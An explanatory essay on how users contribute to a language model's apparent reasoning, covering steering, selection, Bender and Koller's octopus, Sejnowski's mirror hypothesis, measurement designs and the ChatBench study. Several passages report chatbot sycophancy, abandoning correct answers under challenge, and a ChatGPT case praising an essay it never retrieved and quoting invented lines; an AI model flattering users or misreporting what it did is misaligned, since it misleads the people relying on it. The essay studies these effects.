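# How much of a language model's apparent reasoning is supplied by the person talking to it, and how to test for it

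## What the proposal says and where it comes from

A large language model is a program that generates text by predicting, piece by piece, how a text is likely to continue. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude put a model of this kind behind a conversation window, and many people judge how well it reasons by talking with it. The person contributes to the conversation by choosing the questions, interpreting the replies, asking again when a reply disappoints, and deciding which parts to repeat to others. The ability that the person then credits to the model, its *apparent competence*, may therefore have come partly from the person. This proposal builds on an argument about meaning that linguists made in 2020. A neuroscientist put the proposal in its boldest form in 2022, after comparing three interviews with language models.

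Suppose a bakery owner tells a chatbot that her sales have dropped since April and asks what is going on. The chatbot replies, "It may help to look at what changed around that time, and at who used to come in and no longer does." She remembers that the primary school across the road closed at Easter, and that parents used to buy bread on the way home. That evening she tells her husband that the chatbot worked out why the bakery is losing money. But the reply didn't mention the school or the parents, and it would have applied equally well to a gym that was losing members. If she had then typed "You mean the school closing?", the next reply would probably have explained, fluently and in detail, how a school closure reduces business for nearby shops. Someone who read only that second reply would see a correct diagnosis.

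### Why a fluent reply reads as meant

Shanahan's *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) explains that a model takes in text and estimates which tokens (words or parts of words) are likely to come next; the software picks one, appends it and repeats the step. The user's question is part of a longer text, which in Shanahan's example opens with a hidden preface announcing a conversation between a user and a knowledgeable AI agent. Everything the user has typed is also part of the text that the model continues, so a hint in the third message can shape every later reply. Developers also tune the model on the preferences of human raters. The philosophers Stone and Stojnić (2026) point out in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* that this tuning rewards texts that raters like, which doesn't guarantee that it consistently favours texts that convey any particular proposition.

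People bring to this text the habits they have from talking with one another. The philosopher Paul Grice described one of them, which he called the cooperative principle, in "Logic and Conversation" (1975). People in a conversation expect each other to contribute what its purpose requires at that point, and a listener who expects this fills in whatever a remark lacks. A stranded driver who hears that there is a garage round the corner concludes that it is open and sells petrol, though nobody has said so. Likewise, when the reply mentioned a change around April, the bakery owner assumed that there was a relevant one and went looking for it.

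A related habit is Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, which Shanahan quotes him as defining as the strategy of interpreting an entity's behaviour by "treating it as if it were a rational agent". People say that a phone thinks it is in the car park, and this does no harm because nobody takes the phrase literally. Shanahan observes that the line between figurative and literal use blurs with language models. Users can improve a model's answers to reasoning problems by telling it to "think step by step", which makes it harder to remember that the stance was a shorthand.

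The oldest evidence that a simple program can seem to understand its user comes from ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum built in the 1960s as a caricature of a psychotherapist. ELIZA used pattern matching to turn the user's sentences into follow-up questions, and Weizenbaum reported that users felt as though a sympathetic person were talking with them. The sociologist Harold Garfinkel took an interest in ELIZA for this reason. Douglas Hofstadter later used the name *ELIZA effect* for people's tendency to credit a system that converses in ordinary language with far more complicated processes and abilities than it has.

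### Four routes

A person can add to a model's apparent competence in at least four ways, and they call for different remedies.

The most tangible is *steering*, in which the user's messages add hints, corrections or steps of reasoning to the model's input, sometimes without looking like help. A teacher who types "are you sure?" after each wrong answer and moves on after each right one has told the model which answers to change. The final answers will be better than the first because of the teacher's signals, not the model's knowledge of the subject. A step that the result depends on is a *user-supplied inference* if it came from the user. Stone and Stojnić's discussion of sycophancy, the tendency of chatbot replies to drift towards what the user prefers or expects, suggests why steering works so well. In the research they review, chatbots often mimicked a user's mistaken preconceptions and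 frequently abandoned correct answers when the user challenged them. A model therefore looks expert when an expert steers it, and may look confused when the user is confused.

In *semantic completion*, the reader unknowingly fills in or corrects whatever a reply leaves vague, missing or wrong. Stone and Stojnić retell a real case similar to the bakery example. In June 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg published a conversation in which she had asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. She gave it a link to one, and it called the piece "stunning" and praised its emotional clarity, though it had not retrieved the essay. Such praise fits almost any personal essay, and the essay's author is the person best able to think of passages that deserve it. The trouble began when Guinzburg asked about details and ChatGPT quoted lines she had never written, which, unlike the vague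 praise, could be checked against the essay.

In the same conversation, Guinzburg asked how the chatbot would know which pieces were strongest, and its answer was that it would read them as an editor would, paying attention to voice and structure. A user who accepts this answer makes an *intention attribution*, meaning that she explains the replies by aims, beliefs or reasoning that she credits to the model. This can indirectly improve the model's reputation a great deal. A reader who assumes that there is a plan interprets a wrong figure followed by a right one as a mistake that the model noticed, and an irrelevant remark as a subtle one. The reader also credits the model with abilities that the text did not demonstrate, so that someone who believes the chatbot read one essay like an editor will trust its ranking of twenty.

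*Selection* happens when someone keeps the better replies, branches or transcripts and shows only those. It doesn't require anyone to misread a reply. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem in 30 per cent of attempts, each independent of the others. A person who can recognise a solution and tries five times has a probability of 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent, of getting at least one success to show. With two attempts the figure is 51 per cent, so the number of attempts matters as much as the example. Kris McGuffie and Alex Newhouse, who published samples of text from OpenAI's GPT-3 in a study of extremism, stated that every sample came from the first or second attempt, which lets readers allow for selection. Most screenshots on social media are posted without this information.

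Steering leaves evidence in the transcript, while the evidence of selection is in whatever the person discarded. Semantic completion and intention attribution leave no evidence because they happen in the reader's head, and a second reader of the same transcript may well repeat them.

### From the octopus to the mirror

The argument behind semantic completion took its modern form in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), a 2020 paper by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that someone can use e to evoke. Understanding e means recovering i from it. A second relation, C ⊆ E × S, pairs each expression with its conventional meaning s, which stays constant across uses. A speaker with an intent i picks an expression whose conventional meaning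 suits it. The listener reconstructs s from the words, then works out i from s, the situation and a guess at the speaker's state of mind. Much of communication therefore depends on the listener's inferences, even when both parties are human.

In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, a listener interprets messages that have no communicative intent behind them. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate islands and exchange messages over an undersea cable. An octopus, O, taps the cable. It knows no English but learns to predict B's replies very well from statistical patterns. One day O cuts the cable and answers in B's place. A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for comments. O has seen B respond to similar-looking messages, so it sends back "Cool idea, great job!" A may well accept this as a real response, but Bender and Koller write that this is only because "A does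 all the work in attributing meaning to O's response". Then a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, and O has nothing useful to send. Bender and Koller gave the bear message to GPT-2, a 2019 model, which continued it with "You're not going to get away with this!"

The octopus thought experiment involves two separate claims. The first is that a system trained only on the form of language cannot in principle learn meaning, and so would fail a sufficiently sensitive conversational test. This claim is hard to apply to current chatbots because developers have also tuned them on human ratings, and the predicted failure no longer shows up in short conversations. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) found that judges who talked with a person and a machine at the same time identified the human no better than chance when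 the machine was one of three suitably prompted systems. This is little evidence of how much the machines themselves contributed, since people wrote the prompts and the judges' verdicts were also impressions formed in conversation. The second claim is about A's part in the exchange, and it doesn't depend on the first. Even if a model had learned meaning, it could reply "Cool idea, great job!" without studying the catapult, and A could still believe it had.

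In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) applied the point to models that produce whole paragraphs. GPT-3's text stays on topic for long stretches, but they call it only "seemingly coherent" because they think coherence is "in the eye of the beholder". They argue that readers find a text coherent by forming a partial picture of the writer's beliefs and purposes, even when the writer is a stranger. Readers do the same with a language model's text, although on this account there is no person behind it. The philosopher Christoph Durt takes a milder view in *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*. He agrees that a model seems to understand because users so readily interpret its output, but he adds that the patterns it has drawn from human writing make up remarkably well for the wider context it lacks. In his view, the reader completes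 a text that human usage has already shaped to make sense.

Terrence Sejnowski, a neuroscientist at the Salk Institute, extended the argument from single replies to whole conversations. *Large Language Models and the Reverse Turing Test* (Sejnowski, 2022) compares three interviews. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google, talked with Google's model LaMDA about what the characters in a brief story were thinking of one another, and felt increasingly that he was talking to something intelligent. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, asked LaMDA about its feelings and concluded that it was sentient, offering an edited transcript as support. Douglas Hofstadter and David Bender asked GPT-3 absurd questions, got absurd answers and judged it clueless. To explain these differences, Sejnowski suggested that the model "may in fact be a mirror that reflects the intelligence of the interviewer".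 He called this a reverse Turing test because, if so, the conversation would reveal more about the interviewer's intelligence and beliefs than about the machine's.

His best evidence is that GPT-3's answer to the same question changed with its instructions. In the Salk Institute's account, *AI chatbot ChatGPT mirrors its users to appear intelligent* (2023), GPT-3 was asked for the world record for walking across the English Channel and gave a time of 18 hours and 33 minutes. When the user first told it to reply "nonsense" to nonsensical questions, it gave that reply to the Channel question. One sentence from the user thus made the same model look sensible instead of foolish, but that sentence did not mention the Channel. If GPT-3 still answered sensible questions normally after that instruction, then it sorted sense from nonsense itself, and the user's contribution was *elicitation*, which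 means drawing out an ability the model already had rather than supplying the answer.

The three interviews carry less weight because they are anecdotes about two models that developers have since replaced. The interviews also differed in almost everything, including the questions, the model and what the interviewer hoped to find, and any of these differences could explain the opposite verdicts. Sejnowski proposed a proper test, in which raters would score the intelligence of interviewers and of models separately. If the mirror hypothesis holds, the two scores should correlate. Even a strong correlation would leave some doubt, though, because clever interviewers ask harder questions, and a capable model shows its ability only when given hard questions.

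Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, propose the term *linguistic pareidolia*, after the experience of seeing faces in clouds. It means perceiving a human-like mind in language that resembles the products of human thought, when the language is not sufficient evidence of one. They suggest that knowing one is talking to a computer may not be enough to prevent this. They also concede that some psychological descriptions of a model may be correct. Seeing a face in a cloud is always an error, but seeing a capable model as capable is not, so the term is useful only if one can tell the mistaken perceptions from the accurate ones.

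### The case that replies have meaning of their own

Other philosophers think this line of argument gives the reader too much credit. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), Cappelen and Dever blame "excessively anthropocentric" theories of meaning, which are built around human speakers and so exclude machines almost by definition. In *Going Whole Hog* (2025) they go further and claim that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, which asserts, asks, knows and wants things. They say that the impression of talking to someone collapses after a few exchanges with ELIZA but lasts with current models. Freire and colleagues reply that accuracy can decline over long conversations, and that a more convincing performance might simply strengthen the ELIZA effect. The second point is fair, but it applies to any evidence drawn from conversation, so it cannot show that Cappelen and Dever are wrong.

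Stone and Stojnić begin from three propositions that cannot all be true: chatbot replies are meaningful; only communicative intentions can make an utterance meaningful; chatbots have no such intentions. Cappelen and Dever reject the third. Sceptics reject the first, including Hattiangadi and Schoubye in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025). Stone and Stojnić reject the second, drawing on examples from human speech. A tennis player who intends to say "racket" but says "bat" has still said "bat". If a doctor sends a nurse the message "Don't forget the test at 4pm", meant for his own child, the words still mean something, and a nurse who carries out a test at four can fairly claim to have followed instructions. Words get their meaning from a shared history of use and from the process that selects them, and Stone and Stojnić argue that a trained model can be part of that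 history too. Whether it is depends partly on whether the model sorts its input into words (distinguishing a noisy racket from a tennis racket, say) in roughly the way a speaker does, which can be tested empirically.

If Stone and Stojnić are right, "Madrid is the capital of Spain" is true when a chatbot produces it, and the reader has added nothing. This places a real but modest limit on semantic completion, as they acknowledge when they call meaning a low bar and decline to treat it as an endorsement. In their leading example, Guinzburg's conversation, the replies were meaningful and false. Ordinary meaning allows anyone to mark a reply wrong. It does not protect the bakery owner, whose chatbot produced a meaningful sentence that contained no diagnosis, and it has no bearing on steering or selection.

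### A strong form and a weak form

Writers who discuss the proposal tend to confuse two claims. The stronger is that the competence is the user's, and the model only restates in better prose what the user supplied. Sejnowski's mirror, taken literally, is a claim of this kind. It cannot be true of any task on which a model reaches correct results that nobody in the exchange knew, hinted at or could have recognised.

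The weak form is that the user's share in an impressive conversation is usually unmeasured and sometimes large. Proof that a model can solve a problem unaided does not refute this, because the user may still have given it the solution in that conversation. One embarrassing transcript does not establish it for conversations in general either. The share will vary with the task and the person, and it can be negative. For example, Hofstadter and Bender's questions made GPT-3 look worse than it did to a user who first told it that it could call a question nonsense. Sejnowski's evidence supports the weak form for the models he discussed but does not measure the size of the effect.

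## Deciding what is to be measured

Anyone who wants to measure the person's share of a conversation first has to decide whether to remove it. Suppose a hospital is considering letting a language model sort referral letters overnight, unsupervised. It runs a trial in which doctors try the model on old letters, ask again when an answer looks odd, and keep the better reply. The score will be too high, because no doctor will be there overnight to question odd answers. The doctors' share is then a confound, an outside influence that the hospital could mistake for the model's ability. But if the hospital plans to have doctors use the model at their desks, the same trial is close to the right one, and the hospital should keep the doctors' corrections because they are part of what it wants to measure.

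### Keeping the person in

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend testing three conditions on the same tasks: people alone with ordinary tools such as a search engine, the model alone, and people with the model. They study misuse, so they mainly want to know how much more harm a person could do with a model than without one. Their uplift ratio is the score of people with the model divided by the score of people alone. Their synergy ratio divides the score of people with the model by the people's score alone or the model's score alone, whichever is higher. Suppose novices solve 20 per cent of a set of tasks, the model solves 60 per cent, and novices using the model solve 50 per cent. The uplift ratio is 2.5 and the synergy ratio is 0.83. The novices do much better with the model than without it, but worse than the model does alone. An ordinary conversation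 with a chatbot shows only how the person and the model perform together, which is not enough to calculate either ratio.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids *uplift* as a main label because researchers in different fields use the word for different questions, and because it implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support.

A trial in a biology laboratory illustrates the second reason. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants spent 39 four-hour sessions working without guidance on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from a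 known genetic sequence. The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks: growing cells, cloning DNA and producing the virus. The assessors did not know which group each participant was in.

Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), against five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent), a difference well within chance (P = 0.759). In cell culture, 68.8 per cent of the language-model group succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the other group, but this difference was not statistically significant either (P = 0.059). So few people completed the core tasks that the trial could not rule out a sizeable effect in either direction (the 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two completion rates was 0.24 to 2.62).

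Hong and colleagues chose the models based on their results on biology benchmarks, which show how well a model answers prepared questions. The trial measured what beginners achieve in a laboratory when they can consult a model. It needed the beginners because a language model cannot do the physical lab work itself.

### A score with three arguments

Both kinds of study fit one notation. Let Y(m, u, r) be the average score over a fixed set of tasks, where m is the source of the replies, u is the user together with what he or she knows, and r is the scorer. The source may be a language model, another person or an *empty partner*, whose replies cannot carry relevant content because they are, for example, random or shuffled. The scorer may be an answer key, a panel of judges or the user. Each party's contribution is the change in the score when one argument changes and the other two stay the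 same:

- The model's contribution is Y(m, u, r) − Y(m₀, u, r), where m₀ is an empty partner.
- The user's contribution is Y(m, u, r) − Y(m, u₀, r), where u₀ is an *uninformed user*, who does not know the answer and cannot recognise it.
- The scorer's contribution is Y(m, u, r) − Y(m, u, r₀), where r₀ is an answer key or a *displaced reader*, a judge who reads the transcript but took no part in the conversation.

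Hong and colleagues varied m and kept the kind of user and the scoring the same. Their m₀ was the internet alone, so the difference of −1.4 percentage points estimates what language models added for novices who already had the internet. To estimate the user's contribution, they would also have had to test trained virologists in the same laboratory.

In everyday conversations with chatbots, the user u and the scorer r are usually the same person. The bakery owner, for example, judged a reply that she had completed herself. A stranger to the town would have given it no credit for a diagnosis, and that difference in credit is the scorer's contribution. Either the user or the scorer can also introduce selection, since a user may ask five times and submit one reply, or a scorer may discard four of five transcripts. Researchers can control selection by fixing the number of attempts in advance and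 counting all of them.

The choice of u₀ also matters. The *model-alone baseline* is the score when the model gets the task directly, with no user. This score may differ from the score with an uninformed user, who can misread a good reply, give up early or ask a useful question by luck.

The user's and the model's contributions need not add up to the score. A puzzle might require two steps, where only the user knows the first and only the model can carry out the second. Together they solve it, so the score is 1. Replacing the model with an empty partner lowers the score to 0, and so does replacing the user with an uninformed one. Each contribution is therefore 1, for a total of 2 on a single solved puzzle. With a puzzle that either could solve alone, neither replacement lowers the score, so both contributions are 0 even though the puzzle is solved.

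This discrepancy comes from what statisticians call an *interaction*. With the scorer held fixed, the interaction equals Y(m, u) − Y(m₀, u) − Y(m, u₀) + Y(m₀, u₀), which is 1 for the first puzzle and −1 for the second. Whenever it is not zero, a claim that 40 per cent of a result came from the user depends on a rule for dividing the interaction, and a different rule would give a different percentage.

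### Elicitation or supply

Because a user has to type something, researchers have to decide which messages only draw out the model's ability and which supply part of the answer. Suppose a model is asked how far a boat travels in two hours against a current of 50 metres a minute, if its speed in still water is 12 kilometres an hour. The correct solution is to convert the current to 3 kilometres an hour, subtract it from 12, and multiply the remaining 9 by two, which gives 18 kilometres. If the model adds at the second step and answers 30, the user might type "think again", "check the second step" or "the second step should be a subtraction", and a correct answer might follow any of these. One way to tell how much the user supplied is to give the same help to a much weaker model, or to a person who doesn't know the subject, and see whether they now reach the answer too.

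The words "think again" contain no information about boats, so they would not help a person who had no idea how to solve the problem. A model that corrects its answer after reading them has therefore used something it already had. But this is true only if the user would have typed the same words after a correct answer. The teacher who typed "are you sure?" only after wrong answers was also telling the model that its answer was wrong.

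*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured how much the timing of requests for review matters. GPT-3.5 scored 75.9 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The researchers then asked it to review its answers for up to two rounds, using the answer key to stop as soon as an answer was right, and the score rose to 84.3 per cent. When they asked for a review whether or not the answer was right, the score fell to 75.1 per cent after one round and 74.7 after two, so the answer key accounted for the gap of almost ten points between the two procedures.

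Objecting only to wrong answers is especially helpful on multiple-choice questions. Someone who guesses blindly among four options is right a quarter of the time. If a friend objects to each wrong guess and allows up to two more, the guesser is right three-quarters of the time. Newer models may review their work better than GPT-3.5, which is several generations old, but an objection to a wrong answer rules out an option for any model.

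Even so, a single word can draw out a real ability. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested 14 open models that answer without reasoning at length first, placing identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. The models' success rate was on average 64.5 per cent lower, in relative terms, when the error appeared to be their own. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced this shortfall by 89.3 per cent. The models could correct the same errors in a user's message, so they already had the necessary knowledge before "Wait" was added.

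Two features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to ordinary conversations. Every item contained an error, so "Wait" always came when there was something to correct. Tsui also took errors that the models had made on their own and presented them as someone else's, and the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent of them. Models may therefore have little ability to catch most of their natural mistakes, even with an encouraging word.

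"Check the second step" is harder to classify. In the boat problem it nearly reveals the answer, because someone who doubts an addition will naturally try a subtraction, and a weak solver who does so gets 18 without understanding currents. In a long proof whose second step fails for a subtle reason, the same words might not help a weak solver at all. Researchers therefore have to test such a message on the specific problem.

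"The second step should be a subtraction" is a user-supplied inference. Anyone who can convert the units and multiply will now reach 18, but a solver who can't convert the units will still fail. A weaker solver's success therefore shows that the help contained the hard part of the problem, but failure shows much less, because the help may have contained the decisive step while the solver lacked a different one.

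A false hint can help here. The user could tell the model that the second step should be a division and see whether it complies. If the model follows true and false hints alike, it is depending on the user for the step. If it rejects the division and answers 18, it can judge the step for itself, and the true hint looks more like elicitation. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, uses a formal version of this check. It defines capability as the probability of success on a task under an intervention on its prerequisites, the earlier steps on which the task depends. Researchers leave the prerequisites to the model, fill them in correctly or fill them in wrongly, and compare the three probabilities.

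Help can also be divided into finer levels. *Off-Context GRPO* (2026), a paper on a training method, uses five levels of hint: feedback on the failed attempt, a conceptual comparison with the reference solution, a high-level strategy, detailed guidance, and a paraphrase of the full solution. An evaluator could work up through these levels and report the lowest one at which the model succeeds, along with the lowest for a weaker model.

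Forbidding hints from stating the answer doesn't stop them from supplying reasoning. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) limits hints to three sentences and bars them from stating the correct number or option, but it generates them from the correct answer and the model's mistaken reasoning. A hint such as "The second step should be a subtraction" would satisfy those rules.

*Hint Tuning* (2026) gives a model portions of written-out reasoning. The model solved 36 to 50 per cent of problems without a hint and another 23 to 33 per cent with sparse hints. The paper takes this as evidence that the hints activate latent capabilities. It also reports that a few pivotal portions mattered far more than the amount of reasoning shown. But a pivotal step is what a solver without the ability would be missing, so the hints may instead have supplied reasoning the model could not do. The success rates fit both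 interpretations, and giving the same hints to a weaker model would help to distinguish them.

Sometimes a later message completes the task description. Huang and colleagues re-examined an experiment in which a model had to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts. The original prompt did not clearly state that all the concepts had to appear, and feedback then pointed out the missing ones. In a rerun with GPT-3.5, this feedback raised coverage from 53.0 to 61.1 per cent. With the requirement stated in the first prompt, coverage was 81.8 per cent without any feedback, and a round of correction lowered it to 75.1. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey of this research, classes a comparison as unfair if the first answers are not the best the model could have given. A user who explains in her fourth message what she wanted all along has improved the question,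 so a model-alone baseline should include that explanation from the start.

### The same test for people

People need hints too. *Puzzling-Bench* (Sharma, Li et al., 2026) tested models on puzzles from a website where hobbyists set problems for one another and sometimes add hints. Removing the hints lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's score on the hinted puzzles from 55.3 to 44.7 per cent, and Claude Opus 5.5's from 50.0 to 35.0. On puzzles with two or more hints, the losses were 23.5 and 26.3 points. There were only about 40 hinted puzzles, so the overall losses amount to four and six puzzles. Scores on puzzles without hints moved by at most 1.4 points between runs, which suggests that the drop was more than noise. The puzzle-setters, who knew the answers, wrote these hints for human solvers, and few people would say that a hobbyist who used one had not solved the puzzle.

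The parity objection to the whole proposal is that if a user's help counts against a model, similar help should count against a person. By that standard, hardly anyone reasons unaided in conversation. People finish each other's sentences, work out what a vague colleague must have meant, and raise an eyebrow to warn a student in an oral examination that an answer is going wrong.

The objection is right about the standard, and researchers can meet it by adding an arm in which a human partner, h, types the replies. They can then compare the user's contribution in the two arms:

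[Y(m, u, r) − Y(m, u₀, r)] − [Y(h, u, r) − Y(h, u₀, r)]

If the result is close to zero, an informed user improves a person's performance about as much as the model's, so critics can't treat the user's contribution as a weakness particular to the model. If the result is clearly positive, the model benefits more from its user than a person does. Even a result of zero would not show that the model reasoned well, because the user could have led both the model and the person to the answer.

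The human partner should score about as well as the model when each works alone, because a user can add little to a partner who already solves nearly everything. Users should also not know which partner they have, because they may coach a person but try to expose a model's mistakes.

Unequal help has biased comparisons against language models. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, discuss an experiment on sentences with nested clauses, in which people matched verbs to distant subjects better than language models did. Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the task. When he added a few examples to the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) connects such comparisons with what the philosopher Cameron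 Buckner calls *anthropofabulation*, the habit of judging nonhumans against an inflated idea of human competence, which leads observers to excuse mistakes in people that they count against machines.

Scientists who study animal minds have credited animals with both too much and too little ability. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) describes an example of each. The example of over-attribution is Clever Hans, a horse who seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up unconscious cues from his owner. The example of under-attribution is the conclusion, drawn from early studies, that dogs cannot keep track of hidden objects. An experimenter hid a reward in a container, moved the container behind a screen, left the reward there and showed the dog the empty container. The dogs often failed to find the reward, but later work found that the container had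 distracted them, and other tests now suggest that dogs do have the ability.

Removing the user keeps researchers from repeating the mistake people made with Hans, but it may lead them to underestimate the model, as people did with dogs. Millière and Rathkopf separate *performance*, how well a system does on a test, from *competence*, what it can do under ideal conditions. A student can do well without competence by cheating, or know the material and do badly because of panic. A model can also fail for reasons unrelated to competence, such as having to answer at once instead of writing out its steps. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that cannot answer in the format required by a false-belief test, which checks whether one can tell that somebody else is mistaken. The probabilities that the model assigns to the possible continuations may still reveal the competence.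 A user would remove some of these obstacles without supplying any part of the answer. Researchers who remove the user should therefore give the model the full task, an example of the answer format and room to write out its steps, but none of the steps of the solution.

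## Removing the user: what the model scores alone

The hospital that plans to sort referral letters overnight can find out how much its doctors added in the trial by giving the model the same letters with no doctor present and comparing the two scores. The score without a doctor is the model-alone baseline. The model's version, instructions and settings have to stay the same, including the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each word. The hospital also needs a scoring rule that requires no interpretation, such as whether the model named the department that eventually treated the patient.

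A model may answer the same question differently each time, so one run per item isn't enough. If the model is right in a fraction p of n runs, the standard error of that fraction is √(p(1 − p)/n). For an item the model solves half the time, the standard error is 22 percentage points with five runs and 7 with 50.

The comparison should then go item by item, because averages can hide what people did. Suppose the model sorts 150 of 200 letters correctly, with or without doctors. The doctors may have changed no answers, or they may have corrected 30 wrong answers and talked the model out of 30 right ones.

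### ChatBench

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) compared how well people answered questions alone, how well each of two models did alone, and how well people did with each model. The 396 questions covered mathematics at three levels, conceptual physics and moral judgement, and came from MMLU, a widely used collection of multiple-choice exam questions. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8b.

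For the main study they recruited 650 people through Prolific, a website that finds paid participants for research. Each person answered three questions alone and then nine with an unnamed chatbot. Some, chosen at random, had to commit to an answer before opening the chat (the *answer-first* condition), while the others could go straight to the chatbot (*direct-to-AI*). Everyone had to send at least one message per question but could otherwise use the chatbot as they liked. They earned five dollars plus ten cents for each correct answer. The interface prevented people from copying the question, because the researchers wanted to imitate someone who has a question in mind rather than on a page. The published dataset, which also includes two pilot studies, contains 7,336 conversations.

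Each model also answered every question with no person involved, 50 times in each of several formats, at the same temperature as in the chats. In the main letter-only format, the prompt gave five sample questions with their answers, and the model had to reply with a single letter. In the free-text format, the prompt contained only the question and its four options, and the model could write as much as it needed. GPT-4o then picked out the final answer from each text without being told which answer was correct.

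The average scores, in per cent, were:

| Model and subject | People alone | Model alone, letter only | Model alone, free text | Joint, direct-to-AI | Joint, answer-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, elementary mathematics | 78 | 74 | 99 | 92 | 90 |
| GPT-4o, high school mathematics | 41 | 49 | 85 | 70 | 73 |
| GPT-4o, college mathematics | 28 | 44 | 73 | 52 | 52 |
| GPT-4o, physics | 55 | 96 | 97 | 84 | 84 |
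| GPT-4o, moral scenarios | 73 | 80 | 72 | 79 | 78 |
| Llama, elementary mathematics | 81 | 43 | 88 | 86 | 90 |
| Llama, high school mathematics | 45 | 30 | 64 | 62 | 64 |
| Llama, college mathematics | 40 | 30 | 41 | 46 | 48 |
| Llama, physics | 46 | 57 | 62 | 67 | 73 |
| Llama, moral scenarios | 79 | 31 | 49 | 72 | 74 |

The letter-only scores differed from the joint scores by 21 points on average, and the free-text scores by 10. The choice of format can determine whether users seem to have helped. In elementary mathematics, Llama scored 43 per cent with letters only, 88 per cent with free text, and 86 per cent with users who went straight to the chat. Users therefore doubled the letter-only score but made almost no difference compared with free text. The letter-only format had stopped the model from writing out its calculations, which it could do when users asked in the ordinary way.

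GPT-4o did better alone than with a user at all three levels of mathematics and in physics, and each difference was statistically significant. In college mathematics it scored 73 per cent alone and 52 per cent with a user, while people alone scored 28 per cent. This counts against the strong form of the proposal, that the competence belongs to the user, because the users could answer far fewer of these questions than the model and the score fell when they took part. Anyone who judged GPT-4o by these conversations would have underestimated what it could do when given the full written question.

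Llama's results on the moral scenarios look more like the weak form. These questions describe short episodes and ask whether somebody did something clearly wrong. Alone, Llama got 49 per cent right, but people who used it got 72 or 74 per cent. Someone who saw only the joint score would credit the model with about 25 points more than it scored alone. People without a model scored 79 per cent, so there is no sign that Llama helped the people who used it.

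GPT-4o's average lead over Llama across the five subjects was 25 points when the models were tested without users, 9 points when users went straight to the chat, and 5 points when users answered the questions themselves before chatting. Someone who compared the two models by chatting with them could easily think they were nearly equal.

The model-alone score was also a weak guide to which questions people would get right with the model. Across questions, it correlated with the joint score at 0.45 in the direct condition and 0.46 in the answer-first condition. Few people answered each question, which adds noise and lowers the correlation. To measure this effect, Chang and colleagues simulated joint answers that had the same chance of being right as the model's own, with the same number of people per question. The simulated correlations were between 0.88 and 0.94, so noise explains only a little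 of the shortfall from a perfect correlation. Predictions that also used the scores of people alone correlated with the real joint scores at 0.63 (direct) and 0.55 (answer-first). Item response models of joint work, which estimate people's abilities and the difficulty of questions together, are meant to account for some of what remains.

### How users spoil and rescue answers

Chang and colleagues counted a conversation as mirroring the benchmark if the user's first real message repeated the question almost exactly, the model answered it, and the user submitted that answer. Only 34 per cent of conversations met all three conditions. The figure is approximate because GPT-4o classified the conversations. People who can paste a question would presumably mirror the benchmark more often.

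The researchers took the questions that a model alone had answered correctly all 50 times and looked at the conversations about them that still ended in a wrong answer. In most of these conversations, the model did not clearly give the user the right answer. There were more than 300 with GPT-4o. In 36 per cent of them the model gave the right answer but the user chose another, in 43 per cent it gave no clear answer, and in 21 per cent it gave a wrong one. For the 116 conversations with Llama, the corresponding figures were 23, 34 and 43 per cent.

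Chang and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to how people asked their questions. In 69 per cent of the failed GPT-4o conversations and 58 per cent of the Llama ones, the first message was not a close copy of the original question. Often it was a related question that left out something essential, such as a quantity in a mathematics problem. The explanation is plausible, but these percentages don't prove it, because loose wording was common throughout the study. Showing that it caused the failures would require finding it less often in the successful conversations.

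The analysis of rescued answers covered conversations that ended correctly on questions a model alone had got right in fewer than 10 per cent of attempts. The model produced the right answer in 49 per cent of those conversations with GPT-4o and 43 per cent of those with Llama. Some of these users may have drawn out an ability that the benchmark prompt had missed, and others may have supplied a step of the solution. Telling these apart would require reading the transcripts. In the remaining conversations, the user picked the right option without getting it from the model. Some of these users were surely guessing, since there were only four options.

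Chang and colleagues compared every question that had at least five joint answers and found that users lowered GPT-4o's score on 57 per cent of them and raised it on 15 per cent. For Llama, the figures were 39 and 44 per cent. Users helped Llama, the weaker model, more often partly because GPT-4o had many more questions that it always got right alone, and on those a user could only lower the score or leave it unchanged. Chance also accounts for part of the movement in both directions, since some joint scores are based on only five or so conversations.

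In the answer-first condition, the same person answered each question before and after chatting with the chatbot, so comparing the two answers shows the chatbot's effect. It helped more than it hurt. After the chat, 54 per cent of wrong answers became right, and 10 per cent of right answers became wrong.

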